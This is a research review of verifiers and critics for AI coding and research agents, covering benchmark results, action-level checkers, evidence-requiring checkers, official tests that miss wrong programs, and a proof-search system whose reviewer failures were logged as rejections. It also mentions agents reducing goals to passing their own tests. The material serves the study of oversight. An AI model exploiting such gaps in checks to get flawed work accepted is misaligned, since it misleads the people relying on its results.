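The researchers chose SWE-bench tasks partly by how the unchecked agents had performed, which could have inflated the gains. If they reused those runs in the comparison, results on tasks that the agents had failed by bad luck would tend to improve on any new attempt. But several designs with self-checking gained nothing on the same tasks, so this effect was probably small. Each average covers about 600 attempts, so differences of two or three points between designs could easily be due to chance.

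No version of the agent received the critic's exact budget to use another way. The completion gates are a partial substitute, because the strictest ones kept the same agent working until the cost was about one and a half times the original or more. They still gained less than the best critic on Terminal-Bench and about the same on SWE-bench Verified, so extra work alone probably doesn't explain the critic's advantage. A critic running on the agent's own model would have shown whether the fresh context or the different model mattered more. The two larger Qwen models gained 6.7 to 19 points on Terminal-Bench from a critic in their own family, so a critic that can run the work does not seem to need to come from another family.

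Gains from further review shrank quickly. One critic raised the average on Terminal-Bench from 56.8 to 62.7 percent in this test, and a second round of review raised it to 65.6. Two more rounds added only half a point. Using four critics at once scored nearly as well as four rounds (65.8 percent compared with 66.1) and cost less ($0.62 an attempt compared with $0.77), because the agent could address all four reports in one revision. The second round helped some models and hurt others. Qwen3.7-Max rose from 59.5 to 70.2 percent, while Kimi-K2.7-Code fell from 60.7 to 58.3.

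### Checking actions before they run

A checker can also intervene earlier, by comparing several possible next actions and choosing one before the agent carries it out. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested this on all 500 bugs in SWE-bench Verified. Without a checker, the agent, which ran on MiniMax-M2.7, solved 75.5 percent of the bugs.

When the agent proposed five actions at every step and the same model picked the best, success rose by only half a point, to 76.0 percent, while the cost rose to 2.32 times the original. The gain comes from a single run and is well within the range expected by chance. The agent needed fewer steps, 36 instead of 46 on average, but generating and scoring the alternatives cost far more than the shorter runs saved.

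Success fell when the agent was told that a verifier would choose among its proposals and was instructed to offer varied alternatives. It dropped to 70.2 percent with three proposals per step and 69.2 percent with five. The agent's behaviour changed most early in the task, when it would normally move from exploring the code to fixing it. Having to invent alternatives seems to have disrupted that work.

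Zou and colleagues then trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to score each proposed action and ask for alternatives only when the score was low, which happened at 3.4 percent of steps. Success rose to 77.2 percent at 1.09 times the cost, and a similar checker raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 72.6 to 74.3 percent at 1.13 times the cost. These gains are small given that scores varied by around a point between repeated runs, and the cost figures exclude the cost of running the small model. The timing of checks mattered more than their frequency. Checking every fifth step lowered success to 75.0 percent, while checking only in the closing phase, about 4 percent of steps, raised it to 76.6 percent.

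The late checks resemble the critic's review, but the two methods use different evidence. The critic runs finished work and can return a failing case, which shows the agent what to repair. The action verifier predicts whether a command will help before it runs, and can only choose among proposals from the same agent. Many poor actions also do little harm, because the agent sees the result and changes course. The sizes of the gains can't be compared directly, since Zhang and colleagues used a small, selected set of tasks and other models.

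Judging complete attempts did no better. The agent solved 82.2 percent of the bugs at least once in three attempts, so a judge that always picked a correct attempt when there was one could have gained almost 7 points. A judge that ran on the agent's model and compared the recorded attempts by reading them could rarely tell which were correct. It reached only 75.9 percent, at three and a half times the cost.

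### Requiring evidence for a pass

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, built a checker that requires evidence before it accepts an agent's answer. A language model first works out what the task requires without seeing the agent's account of its work, so the agent cannot reduce the goal to passing the tests it ran. Other model calls propose checks, run them and review the results. Ordinary code then calculates the verdict, and a check that crashes or cannot run never counts as a pass.

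The researchers ran the same agent once on each task with the checker and once without it. The checker used the agent's own model, gpt-5.6-luna, and returned counterexamples while the agent was still working:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Solved without the checker | Solved with it | Solved only with it | Solved only without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, public problems | 12 | 8 | 11 | 3 | 0 |
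| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 87 | 63 | 73 | 16 | 6 |
| CyberGym, finding inputs that crash vulnerable software | 50 | 37 | 45 | 11 | 3 |

Across the three benchmarks, the agent gained 30 tasks and lost 9. McNemar's statistic for those counts is 11.3, far above the 3.84 needed for significance, so the overall gain is unlikely to be due to chance. The evidence for each benchmark alone is weaker. The statistic is about 4.6 each for Terminal-Bench and CyberGym, and 3.0 for the 12 mathematics problems.

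On one of those problems, the agent at first gave the same wrong answer with and without the checker. That answer differed from the right one by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for an ordinary numerical comparison to detect. The checker refuted it with an algebraic argument, and the agent then corrected it.

The checked agent took about ten times as long as the unchecked one, and the comparison included no unchecked agent that could use the same amount of time for further attempts. On FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, the harness also sent the agent back to work up to three times if it tried to stop without a verdict. Some of the gain may therefore come from extra work. Still, the result suggests that a model can usefully check its own work when it has to run something, unlike in most of the experiments where models checked their own work without new evidence.

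Running the work also helped the checker choose among finished attempts. Sun and colleagues gave it five recorded attempts at each of 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. The choice mattered in only 36 tasks, where some attempts had passed and others had failed. The checker picked a successful attempt in 30 of these, compared with 24 for a judge that used the same model but only read the records. A judge using a different model had scored about 28 in earlier published results. The scoring was slightly generous, because a task counted as solved if any of several attempts tied for first place had passed. Each check took tens of minutes, compared with seconds for the judge that only read the records.

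The six mistakes had three causes. In two cases, the checker compared the agent's result with data that the agent itself had produced, so the check was circular. In two others, it read the task too literally, rejecting one valid program because it imported a standard Python module that the task had not named. The last two checks needed software that would not run in the test environment. A stronger model corrected some other errors but repeated both the circular check and the overly literal reading.

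### When the tests are wrong

Executable checks can only find failures in the cases they cover. One Terminal-Bench task asks for a fast program that calculates the dominant eigenvalue of a matrix and a matching eigenvector. One agent's program passed every official test, but Sun and colleagues' checker tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the program returned a wrong eigenvector. The official correctness tests reset the random number generator each time, so they tried only one matrix of each size. The speed test used 100 more per size but didn't check the answers.

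A formal proof has a similar limit, because it shows only that a program meets its written specification. If the specification mistakenly required a function to ignore leap years, a proof checker would accept a proof that the function does so. In *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, AI provers solved nearly all the valid problems in two benchmarks that require machine-checked proofs of correct code. They also found errors in the benchmarks' specifications and programs.

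A test of a code checker can mislead when most of the programs in it are faulty. *Multi-Agent Code Verification via Information Theory* (Rajan, 2025) describes a checker with four agents, one each for correctness, security, performance and style, that looked for suspicious patterns in code without running it. On 99 short programs, it caught 76 percent of the faulty ones but also flagged half of the correct ones. Rajan reported that going from one agent to four raised accuracy from 32.8 to 72.4 percent, and took the low correlation between the agents as a sign that they found different bugs.

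The paper's figures cast doubt on this. The 32.8 percent is an average over all four agents, three of which flagged almost nothing. The correctness agent alone scored 75.9 percent, so adding the other three lowered accuracy. That test had only 29 programs, 24 of them faulty, and a checker that rejected everything would have scored 83 percent. On the full set of 99, rejecting everything would also have beaten the system, by 72 to 69 percent. The low correlation does not show that the agents complement each other either, since an agent that rarely flags anything will rarely agree with one that does.

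### How a checker's mistakes enter a system's memory

An unsolved problem may have neither a known answer nor a formal version that a proof checker can read. In *VIVA LA VIDA*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) studied a system of agents that searched for a proof of an open result about error-correcting codes. Its three runs took 186 hours and cost $5,694 in total. When an agent claimed a complete proof, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed it, and the system accepted the proof only if all three approved.

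The system rejected all twelve attempts that reached the reviewers. Ten of these rejections were inevitable because Claude's review ended in an error or in output the software could not read, and the software recorded either failure as a rejection. Nothing alerted the researchers during the runs, because these failures looked the same in the records as rejections from a working reviewer.

Gemini approved three claimed solutions to the problem that GPT rejected. If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the system would have announced a solution three times. No expert has examined the three proofs, and the experiment doesn't show whether a second review by Gemini would also have blocked them.

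The rejections then affected later work through the system's library of lemmas, short proved statements that agents could look up and reuse. The system extracted lemmas from reviews as well as from attempted proofs, and 24 of the 93 it added came from reviews of rejected proofs. One reviewer had pointed out that a calculation gives 4/9, "not 5/8" as the proof claimed. The library stored this correction as a separate result without recording that it belonged to a failed argument, so an agent that found it later would see it as an established fact about the problem.

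Of the library's 1,469 answers to agents, 174 (11.8 percent) cited at least one lemma taken from a review. Nearly all of these 174 answers went to the run that used GPT-5.4 to write proofs. None of that run's own attempts had reached the reviewers, so the lemmas came from the other runs, which shared the library.

Xu and colleagues measured how often agents saw these lemmas, but not whether the lemmas did harm. Some were true but useless, and the other 69 also came from unverified proofs. A research assistant that keeps notes between reports could have the same problem. If a checker writes "the opening date would be 1933 if the travel page were right" and the system saves the date without the condition, a later report may cite 1933 as a checked fact. The system should store each note with its source and verdict. If the check itself fails, the system should record the verdict as missing, not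 as a rejection.

### What carries over to factual prose

Code can check some claims in a report. It can open every link, confirm that a quotation appears on the cited page, recalculate a percentage and compare dates across sections. If a report says that the Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937 and held its record until 1964, a program can reject the statement that it held the record for 31 years. But the program cannot establish that the bridge opened in 1937, because that requires a model to find a source and decide whether to trust it.

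The benefit of a separate critic probably carries over in part to factual writing. Zhang and colleagues also tested their designs on 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as a playable game and a tool for exploring sales data. These tasks had no automatic tests, so people compared the results without knowing which version had been checked. The critic's versions won more often than they lost, by 13 to 24 percentage points, while telling the model to check its own work had a slightly negative effect. A critic can therefore help when people have to judge the result. But this critic could run what it was checking, for example by playing the game, which isn't possible with a paragraph of history.

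False alarms are also more dangerous in prose than in code. A coding agent that receives a mistaken bug report can run the reported case, see that it works and leave the code alone. A writing agent that receives a mistaken correction can only weigh its own view against another source or another model's opinion. It is therefore more likely to replace a true statement with a false one, so checking starts to help only at a higher base error rate.

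Most of the clean evidence about checkers comes from tasks with tests or known answers, which give a checker the most to check against. A gain of 6 to 9 points on Terminal-Bench is therefore a poor guide to how much a checker would improve a research assistant, especially since correcting texts that already drew on search results often raised scores by a point or less. The team could add the executable checks first, because they take few resources to run and rarely raise false alarms.
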